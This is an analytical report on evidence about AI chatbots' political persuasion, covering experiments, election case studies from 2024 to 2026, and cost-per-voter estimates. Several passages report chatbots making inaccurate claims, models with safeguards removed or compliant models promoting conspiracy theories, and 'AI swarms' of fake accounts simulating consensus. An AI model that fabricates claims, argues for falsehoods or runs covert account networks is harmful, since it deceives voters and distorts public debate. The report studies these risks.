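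The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers instructed a large open model to make up information, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may appear because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones. Participants are unlikely to notice them. In the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

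Errors may also be more common on one political side. Nature Asia reports that in the election experiments, chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well AI can argue for something that is probably false. The paper is an expanded version of the conspiracy study in which a debriefing reversed the chatbot's effect. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued either for or against it.

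Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed promoted it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The standard GPT-4o produced almost the same results. On average, the truth had no clear advantage, although arguments against the theory produced more very large changes in belief. The experiments had no control group that discussed something else, but Costello and colleagues cite earlier studies in which belief barely changed in such groups.

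Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its ability to debunk them nearly intact. It failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In the rest, it could still mislead people with true claims that lacked context. David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy, levers and election studies, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

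The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all raised belief in the theory substantially when Costello and colleagues asked them to. GPT-5.2 complied only about a fifth of the time and mostly argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. A determined actor would choose another model, but most people use whatever chatbot they already have.

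Changes in private belief didn't carry over fully to what people said they would post. After a debunking conversation, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. False beliefs from a chatbot may therefore spread less readily from person to person than the change in belief suggests.

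### From opinions to actions

Campaigns also want people to act, and persuading them to do so requires different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

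Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the action, produced a gain of 23.7 points. Effects on opinions and on signing showed no correlation across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, though 15 versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

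The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition and the behaviour of people who did. The extra signatures therefore came largely from mobilising existing supporters, which can work even when opinions are settled. But signing a petition takes a minute and happened straight after the conversation, so the effect may not carry over to voting, which takes longer and may be weeks away.

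Donations show a similar pattern. In the last of their experiments comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity, although in this experiment they had to type. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

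### AI on the telephone

Most of these experiments used text, but campaigns can also use AI to phone people. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a 2026 study in *PNAS*, AI agents called 4,300 Americans and tried to change their views on a political subject. The agents had either a male or a female voice, assigned at random, and followed the same instructions in both cases.

*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study of AI calls that lasted two to three minutes and dealt with government spending on defence or on help for the poor. GPT-4o composed the replies, and the researchers used 14 synthetic voices. On average, people moved towards the AI's position, more so on defence than on help for the poor.

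Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. Female voices did somewhat worse when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. The experiment compared voices only with each other, so it can't show whether a call is more persuasive than text. Participants also knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, whereas a campaign that calls people without warning would first have to keep them from hanging up.

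### How long the effects last

In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Someone who had moved four points towards the opposing candidate would keep a little over one point of that shift.

The longest follow-up, in September 2026, contacted people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or an expert human persuader. The AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A campaign that replaces human persuaders with AI in the spring would keep only about a quarter of its immediate advantage by a winter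 election, unless it can get voters to talk to the AI again.

These effects are small, but they make it unlikely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since people would have little reason to keep pretending for months.

### Whether conversations escape saturation

By late summer 2024, the American participants had been hearing about Donald Trump for nine years, and most had presumably seen plenty of political ads. Opposing voters still moved by up to four points after talking with a chatbot for six minutes. This is good evidence that a conversation can have some effect even when the arguments are familiar and opinions are fairly settled.

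Crowded information environments appear to make conversations with AI less persuasive, since chatbots moved opinion much further on the Massachusetts ballot measure and on British policy questions than on the presidential race. Other differences between the experiments could explain part of this gap, but the gap fits the model of belief updating, in which saturation reduces the effect of conversations more slowly than that of single messages.

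The experiments provide much less evidence about persuasion when many things compete for people's attention, because the paid participants had no such distractions. Under these conditions, ads also persuade voters who have seen many campaigns, yet Hewitt and colleagues expect the ads' effect in the field to be only about a hundredth as large. Participants' past exposure to ordinary campaigning is therefore no evidence that a chatbot's effect would hold up outside the survey.

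Conversations might still lose less of their effect than ads do. Much of the shrinkage for ads probably comes from people who look away, and someone who has typed replies for ten minutes must have paid some attention. Most of the loss for conversations would come earlier, when people decide whether to start one. In the accounting formula, the effect per engaged person could hold up fairly well while take-up falls sharply. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sustain such conversations a critical bottleneck. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence.

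Rivals can also respond to a chatbot without answering its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28%. A campaign could send such a warning to all its supporters without knowing which of them had talked to the other side's chatbot. This would be only a partial defence, since nearly three quarters of the effect remained.

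Experience with AI might make people harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than other participants, while people with more trust in AI changed theirs more. Neither finding shows cause and effect. As chatbots become part of everyday life, use and trust could both rise and have opposite effects on how easily people are persuaded.

The latest of these tests used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones. It is unclear how much more persuasive those are. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious jump in persuasiveness between the models they tested in August 2025 and the newer ones they tested in November, although the two experiments differed in other ways. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o. Its explicit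 permission to invent evidence may partly explain the difference, but the newer models were generally better at debunking as well.

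## Whether more AI content reaches more people

AI has made text, images and video cheap to produce, which raises the number of messages. In the accounting formula, lower production costs don't directly raise the number of people reached or the effect on each of them. Extra messages help a campaign only if they reach new people or work better on the people it already reaches.

### Why extra supply may not find an audience

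People have limited time for politics, and AI doesn't increase it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* forecasts that most people will still consume relatively little political news even when AI is widely used, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure. New messages would then compete with old ones for the same limited time.

A few items get most of people's attention. Social media platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to respond to them, so a post that does well early on can reach millions of people while most others reach almost nobody. Advertisers can pay to get around the ranking, but how many people see the ad depends on their budget. A language model doesn't lower the price of an ad slot, and it increases the number of posts competing for a place in the feed.

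In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call distribution the key bottleneck for influence operations. Like Simon and Altay, they doubt that there is unmet demand for more misinformation, since it goes mainly to a small group of partisans who already agree with it and consume a lot of it. People outside this group are hard to convince whether or not AI made the content.

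Kapoor and Narayanan say this analysis may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well. It is less convincing where one side has had little access to the public, or where a subject is so new that nobody has yet supplied what people want to hear about it.

### A hundred times the audience

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's total impact depends on how much it persuades each person and on how many people see it. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more impact than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

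| Message | People who see it | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Twice as persuasive | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Ordinary, with a hundred times the audience | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

A writer with only 1,000 viewers would have to persuade every one of them to match the last message. The archive of campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed supports the claim about persuasiveness. Ads 50% better than average were quite common in the archive, but ads a hundred times better would be impossible.

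The comparison assumes that the larger audience is as persuadable as the smaller one. But a post may spread widely because supporters pass it to each other. If 95% of the 100,000 viewers already agreed with the message and it persuaded 1% of the rest, it would win over 50 people. That is far fewer than 1,000, but more than the 20 won over by the better-written message.

Even a tiny effect can add up across a large audience. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) pooled hundreds of experiments on public health ads and estimated that they raised knowledge by 1.23 percentage points, or about 12,300 people per million reached. Despite the ads' wide reach, the study found no detectable effect on willingness, one of the measures closest to getting vaccinated. The reach also came from paying for ads, and cheaper copy can't replace that spending.

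The exposure argument explains why some messages matter more than others, but AI's marginal impact depends on what AI changes. Suppose AI doubles a message's persuasiveness without changing the size of its audience. In the example, someone with 1,000 viewers persuades ten more people, and someone with 100,000 viewers persuades 1,000 more. Better persuasion therefore helps most those who already have a large audience, such as party leaders, broadcasters and wealthy advertisers. But many of them already have good writers, so they have little to gain from AI's help with static messages.

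### When lower costs do buy reach

A campaign that saves money on production can spend it on showing its ads to more people. The table uses Hewitt and colleagues' assumption that an ad costs $15,000 to make, and supposes that an AI version costs $500. Showing either ad is assumed to cost $25 per thousand impressions, the price of Facebook ads in 2020.

| Total budget | Impressions with an ordinary ad | Impressions with an AI ad | Gain |
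|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 200,000 | 780,000 | 290% |
| $100,000 | 3.4 million | 4.0 million | 17% |
| $5 million | 199.4 million | 200.0 million | 0.3% |

AI nearly quadruples the reach of the smallest campaign but barely changes the reach of the largest. At the 0.35 votes per thousand impressions that Allcott and colleagues estimated for the 2020 presidential race, the smallest campaign would win about 270 votes instead of 70, a difference that can decide a school board election. The estimate is uncertain because its interval includes zero, but ads may work better for unfamiliar local candidates than for presidential ones.

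If every small campaign does the same, they will bid against each other for the same ad slots and push up the price. Some of the savings would then go to the platforms.

The reach of unpaid posts depends more on chance, and AI lets people make more attempts. Suppose that one post in a thousand reaches 100,000 people and every other post reaches 50. Someone who writes 100 posts has about a 10% chance that at least one will reach 100,000 people, and can expect about 15,000 views in total. Someone who uses AI to write 10,000 posts is almost certain to have at least one reach that many, and can expect about 1.5 million views.

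This is probably the best argument that volume matters for unpaid content, but it assumes that the ten-thousandth post has the same chance of going viral as the first. Posts from one source compete for the same followers, and platforms can restrict accounts that post constantly. If thousands of people try the same thing, the odds fall for all of them, because a hundred times as many posts won't lead to a hundred times as many viral ones.

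#### Testing many versions

A campaign that produces more content also has more versions to choose from, if it can find out which one works. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use AI to predict how voters may respond to an ad, which is much faster and cheaper than polling. Republicans also use MiroFish, a platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people.

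The value of such tests depends on how well their predictions match real voters' responses. If the predictions were perfect and the ads' effects varied as much as assumed earlier, the best of ten ads would be about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average. If the correlation between the predictions and the ads' true effects were only 0.3, the ad that tested best would be about 1.2 times as persuasive as the average. A low correlation is plausible, because Hewitt and colleagues found no feature of an ad that reliably predicted its success. Still, a 20% gain is attractive to a campaign that could never have afforded real tests, as long as it can pay to show the ad.

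### Fake accounts and simulated consensus

Many messages can also persuade people by making an opinion look popular. Someone unsure about a new housing development may sensibly take it as a good sign if most of the neighbours seem to support it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that "AI swarms" could exploit this. These are groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate, blend into communities and create the appearance of agreement.

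Accounts that all post the same text are easy to spot. A language model can give each account its own style, history and reasons, so that readers mistake the accounts for independent people.

Swarms would probably be most effective where few people are posting. Suppose 30 residents have commented on a ballot measure in a town's Facebook group, 18 against it and 12 in favour. Fifteen fake supporters would turn that into a majority of 27 to 18 in favour. In a national argument with 3,000 comments split in the same way, 15 fake comments would raise the share in favour by a fraction of a percentage point. An operator could produce the same majority there with 1,500 fake comments, but would have to run many more accounts without getting caught.

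Fake accounts might also increase a message's reach. Ranking systems treat likes and replies as signs of interest, so a swarm of accounts that responds to its own posts could push them in front of real people. That would let AI raise exposure, which the essay on mass persuasion identifies as the factor with more room to grow. But running a thousand believable accounts takes more than writing their posts. The accounts also have to get past the platforms' authentication and verification systems, which Hackenburg and colleagues say will probably become stricter as AI gets more powerful.

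There is little evidence so far that simulated consensus changes minds on a large scale. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed export controls and argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That may be true of each post, but the concern about swarms of fake accounts is that hundreds of posts together make a position look normal. Testing this would require showing people whole threads with and without the fake accounts, then measuring what they think and what they believe others think.

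### Covert influence operations

*Generative propaganda*, by Wack and colleagues (2025), found that AI tools helped a state-backed site publish more, and that its articles remained about as persuasive in a survey experiment. But articles have to reach readers before they can change opinions. If the same few readers now have twice as many articles to choose from, the site has gained very little.

Operations that OpenAI has exposed had trouble finding readers. In its first report on the subject, as Tadepalli describes it, OpenAI rated five operations on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none gained traction with real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

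These cases fit the view that distribution is the bottleneck, since the operators could write what they needed with AI but still had no audience. They are weaker evidence about AI persuasion in general. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects among its own users, so it would miss one that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. A campaign with a very large audience would probably attract investigators however it wrote its posts, so a hidden success on that scale is unlikely, but a small operation that influenced one town or a few hundred officials could easily escape notice.

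That first report also dates from 2024, and models have become much more capable since. Better writing would not have helped operations that nobody read, but newer systems that can run accounts for months and gain real followers might help such operations find readers. The early failures are little evidence of how well those systems would do.

### The 78 AI uses catalogued in 2024

The 2024 elections gave researchers their first large collection of real cases. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI in those elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

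For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They put the cost at no more than a few hundred dollars per case. Even at $500 per case, AI would have saved the deceivers less than $20,000 in total.

In the best-known case, a phone message in a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The message was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. Other deceptions needed even less technology. Someone removed the word "not" from a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the US election, such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

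This is good evidence that AI wasn't necessary for the deceptions people noticed, but it doesn't show that the people who made them would have done so without AI. A political party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that cost would deter many hobbyists, as would the trouble of finding and instructing an actor. The low cost estimates therefore imply that AI adds little for organised campaigns, though it may add more for individuals.

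The catalogue also includes only cases that somebody spotted. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the total could be low because AI fakes were a small problem or because the database has gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. Fact-checkers tend to notice fake videos of famous people, but a thousand AI-written comments in local forums would probably never enter either list.

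### Hungary in 2026

Hungary's parliamentary election is a better test of what happens when a powerful actor uses AI heavily and reaches the public. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that the governing party, Fidesz, could no longer rely on political ads on social media because of a ban, so it flooded the platforms with other content, much of it AI-generated. The videos showed the horrors of war, or portrayed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president and the head of the European Commission. When platforms removed ads that broke the rules, advertisers put them up again immediately, and some stayed online for hours.

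In late March 2026, the Political Capital Institute surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults by telephone and found that 73% had come across AI-generated content on social media. Of those who had seen deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. Some 37% of respondents said they had at some point believed manipulated content was genuine. Fidesz lost the election despite this widespread exposure to AI-generated content.

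A lack of reach can't explain that defeat. The content also fooled people, although the survey probably misjudges how many, because people can't report a deception they never discovered. The likelier explanation is that people can be misled by a video without changing their vote. A voter might believe for a day that a clip of Magyar was real and still want a change of government because of the state of the hospitals.

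Krekó and colleagues suggest several reasons for the defeat. Voters trusted Magyar more than the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Magyar could rebut false claims directly. The opposition talked about healthcare, education and corruption, which voters cared about most. People had also grown tired of government disinformation, which would be a case of saturation limiting the harm. In addition, 90% of respondents called the use of AI-generated or manipulated content in politics entirely unacceptable, so the videos may have put some voters off.

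The survey doesn't show how much any of these mattered, and it can't show how Fidesz would have done without AI. The party's messages about Ukraine didn't depend on AI, and neither did some of its distribution. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "programme" for the opposition party, Tisza, that included a tax on pets, which a human writer could also have invented. A printed tabloid about these invented promises reached every household by post, despite a court ruling.

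Krekó and colleagues also mention Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which a widely shared deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly won. They say audio deepfakes might have moved voters towards Smer, which won Slovakia's last parliamentary election. Both results could have occurred even if the deepfakes had no effect, so the difference between them doesn't show that the fakes failed in Ireland and worked in Slovakia.

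### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which campaigns spent large sums on AI-made ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. The group's counts for 2026 rose quickly.

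| Count published or running to | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |

By November the figure had reached at least $187 million, and Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for the AI industry makes their voters more likely to accept such ads.

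All these counts are too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified ads through news reports, disclaimers and its staff's own viewing. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads it had found by September lacked one. These methods would miss an ad with an AI-written script and ordinary footage. Researchers may also have missed more ads in 2024, when they had less reason to look, so the more than 3,000-fold increase is only a rough indication.

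In another way, the $187 million figure exaggerates the role of AI, because it counts the full cost of promoting any ad containing AI material. Rogelberg reports that this material ranges from a substitute for stock footage of a handshake to a fabricated candidate. If a campaign would have run the handshake ad anyway with real footage, AI added almost nothing to its persuasive effect. The total was also less than 3% of all ad spending in the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

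The 220 video ads found by October were backed by an average of about $620,000 each. Like ordinary ads, they reached people because someone paid for the slots.

Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, paid a six-figure sum for a campaign with a deepfake of James Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). PolitiFact found that the group's AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. That many impressions might win about 490 votes at Allcott and colleagues' central estimate, or about 1,050 at the top of their interval. For comparison, more than eight million Texans voted in the 2018 Senate race.

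This calculation treats the deepfake as an average political ad. A shocking video might persuade more people, and news coverage can spread its message for free to people who never saw the ad. Readers of some stories learn that the video is fake, but Ridout warns that people who recognise an ad as AI may still absorb its false claims.

### What the polling errors show

Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the midterms. If AI messages were changing minds, voters should have swung late towards the side that used them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli calls the lack of evidence of persuasion in the overall results the most compelling sign that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the real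 world.

The polls did underestimate Democrats. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the House, Senate and governors' races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. The gap was larger in the national House vote. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that early estimates gave Democrats a 13-point lead, against 8.9 in the polls. Morris later put the lead at about 14.

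But a gap between polls and results can reveal only persuasion that happened too late for the polls to record. Morris compares the results with polls from the last three weeks. By 11 October, just before those weeks began, at least $137 million of the eventual $187 million had gone into AI ads. If these ads had won votes, the final polls would have counted those voters as Republicans, and their votes would not have added to the gap.

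That leaves at most about $50 million for the final stretch. If that money won votes at television's rate of about $200 each, Republicans would have gained about 250,000 votes, or about 0.2 points in a national electorate of 110 million, roughly the size of recent midterms. That gain would be the effect of the advertising as a whole. If AI made the ads 50% more persuasive than ordinary ones, it would add another 0.1 points, which would be too small to detect given a typical polling error of 2.8 points.

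#### Turnout and other causes

The error also has a more ordinary explanation. Pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote, and Morris attributes most of the error to bad guesses, particularly in models that relied heavily on past voting. In the September and October polls by Morris's own newsletter, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, compared with a final margin of about 14.

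Republicans did slightly better than the polling of those definite voters suggested. The difference is small and could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence either way about whether AI persuasion worked. But Tadepalli's reasoning would treat it as weak evidence that it did, so the answer that reasoning gives depends on which polls are used.

To avoid missing Trump voters, many pollsters adjust their samples to match people's party or past vote, as nearly 70% of national polls did in 2024. Rothschild suggests that this adjustment may itself have caused an error in 2026, when many Trump voters stayed at home. In *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos says that a gap between polls and results can come from late developments, faulty polls, or both.

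Other campaigning also makes the results harder to interpret. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 93% of Senate ad spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina supported Democrats in the second half of October. This advantage may not explain why Democrats beat their polls by almost ten points in Georgia and about nine in North Carolina, because they also beat them by about nine points in Texas, where only a third of the spending supported them.

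AI ads may even have lost Republicans votes. Democrats mostly avoided them and presented them as the mark of a party that "doesn't care about the truth", according to a Washington Post report in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). If that argument persuaded voters, AI affected the election in the opposite direction from the one its users intended. The overall result would be the same whether the ads did nothing or won over some voters and drove away as many others.

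#### How large an effect the results can rule out

Tadepalli's argument is much stronger against the idea that AI swung millions of votes at the last moment. Suppose late AI messages had moved the national margin five points towards Republicans. Without them, Democrats would have beaten their polls by about 8.5 points, three times the typical error. An error that large is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it happened in the year AI ads arrived and hid their effect.

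Comparing races with each other would be only slightly better than looking at the national total. If polling errors vary from race to race with a standard deviation of five points, comparing the 11 Senate contests with the most AI advertising in Morris's data to the 11 with the least would reliably detect only a difference of about six points or more in the margin. Campaigns also choose where to run these ads, and if they use them in races that are going badly, the ads will appear to lose votes.

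To solve the problem of choice, a campaign could randomly assign media markets to get either AI-made ads or ordinary ones on equal budgets, much as Rick Perry's campaign did with the timing of its ads. Because every market would get ads, the comparison would measure what AI adds rather than the effect of advertising itself.

A trial of a single ad would still need an impractically large sample. If an ordinary ad shifts the vote by the 0.015 points that Hewitt and colleagues estimate and an AI version is 50% better, the difference is 0.0075 points. A simple trial would need about 700 million people in each group to detect it, more than twice the population of the United States. A feasible trial would have to test whole programmes, as Acronym did, by comparing months of heavy AI advertising with months of heavy ordinary advertising. It would also need a better measure of vote choice than public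 turnout records provide.

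## How many people will engage with an AI that tries to persuade them

A campaign that buys an ad slot can be fairly sure that some people will at least glance at the ad. It can't be as sure that voters will talk to an AI, because they have to notice the invitation, decide to answer it and stay long enough to hear the arguments, without the payment that participants in survey experiments get.

### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

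In 2026, many US campaigns sent text messages inviting voters to chat with an AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and instruct on how to engage voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI".

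A Republican strategist quoted in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* says that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over when somebody replies. Voters therefore decide whether to reply before the AI has written anything, so its skill in argument can't do much to persuade them to.

The clearest public figures come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages introduced a "virtual assistant" and invited questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The conversations took place in under three weeks, according to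 Deseret News (2026). Taylor won easily, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how many votes the chatbot added.

Companies that sell these systems report higher rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both claims could be true if the company texts the same people repeatedly. At five texts each, 2.5 million texts would reach 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be 5% of them. The campaign would still pay for all five texts.

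Subtext, which provides the texting software for another AI system, claims that 2% of nearly 71,000 texts received replies. It describes its peak rate of 4.77% as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%. By that standard, the Wisconsin chatbot's reply rate was about typical for a texting programme. Vendors also have an incentive to publicise their best campaigns, and some replies may just be requests to stop.

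### What a million texts might achieve

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people and 1.7% of them reply, a rate between the Wisconsin figure and Subtext's average. If 15% of those 17,000 people converse at length, the middle of Santalucia's range, the chatbot has 2,550 long conversations. If 5% of the people in those conversations change their vote, the campaign gains about 128 votes, before any decay in the effect. If all 1,000,000 people had conversed at length and the same share had changed their vote, it would have gained 50,000.

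The rate of five in a hundred is an assumption, because no one has measured how often a campaign's chatbot changes a vote. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Votes changed |
|---|---|
| None | 128 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 68 |
| 4.77% reply, Subtext's peak | 358 |
| 10% of those who reply converse at length | 85 |
| 20% of those who reply converse at length | 170 |
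| 1 in 100 change their vote | 26 |
| 10 in 100 change their vote | 255 |

The campaign gains nine votes with the lowest value of every factor and 954 with the highest. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of what the campaign would gain with full take-up at the original rate of persuasion.

For a presidential race, one in a hundred is probably more accurate than five, since even opposing voters in the 2024 experiment moved by at most about four points out of 100. Ten in a hundred is more plausible for a judge few voters have heard of. The effect also fades, and if a third of it remains after a month, as in that experiment, 128 votes become 43.

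The example also leaves out the 14,450 people who reply but soon stop. If a brief exchange changed the vote of one in a hundred of them, it would add about 145 votes, more than all the long conversations combined. Hardly any research covers exchanges this short, because experiments usually require two or three rounds.

Volunteers could have answered the same texts, so AI's marginal impact is smaller than 128 votes. At ten minutes each, the 2,550 conversations would take 425 hours, which a large campaign could staff. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, ordinary survey workers moved opinion a little over a third as far as AI did. If the same ratio applied to votes, volunteers would win about 46, and using AI instead would add about 82. With full take-up, the conversations would take about 167,000 hours, and few campaigns could find enough volunteers. Low take-up therefore also removes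 much of AI's labour advantage, except for small campaigns with no volunteers to spare.

To match television's rough price of $200 per vote, a million texts could cost at most $25,600, or about 2.6 cents each, including the cost of the AI. After the persuasive effect had decayed for a month, the limit would be less than a cent per text.

### The price of a persuaded voter

The best-known figure on take-up comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk politics with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 (1.2%) wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 (0.9%) at least twice. An August 2026 feature in *Science*, as summarised in Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), gives the result as 73 of 8,000.

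The result measures how well an ad of this kind works. Many of the other 99% probably scrolled past the ad without reading the offer, so they can't all be counted as refusing to talk to an AI. Some might have agreed if a friend had asked them.

Chen and colleagues ran the test as part of a method for comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A campaign pays to get people to receive the message, but only some of them accept it, so:

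**cost per persuaded voter = cost of engaging one person / share of engaged people persuaded**

The researchers assume a persuasive effect of five percentage points, roughly what remained about a month after a conversation in a survey experiment on tuition fees for immigrants. They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the AI. Meta ads that offered no payment cost $3.68 per conversation, including five cents for running the AI, or $74 per persuaded voter ($3.68 / 0.05). Ads offering $1 cost $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

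For comparison, Chen and colleagues considered an unskippable YouTube video ad. In the survey experiment, a video of a teacher persuaded people about as well as the chatbot did. They assume that the video would have only 1% of that effect in ordinary life, or 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, the ad would cost $100 per persuaded voter.

#### How the assumptions drive the result

Chatbots look cheaper here, but mainly because Chen and colleagues reduce the video's effect by 99% and leave the chatbot's unchanged. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, citing experts' tendency to overestimate persuasion. They also took their price for YouTube ads from campaign professionals, although the price in Google's data was $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. The table shows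 how changing one of these choices affects the results.

| Assumptions | Video ad, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–74 |
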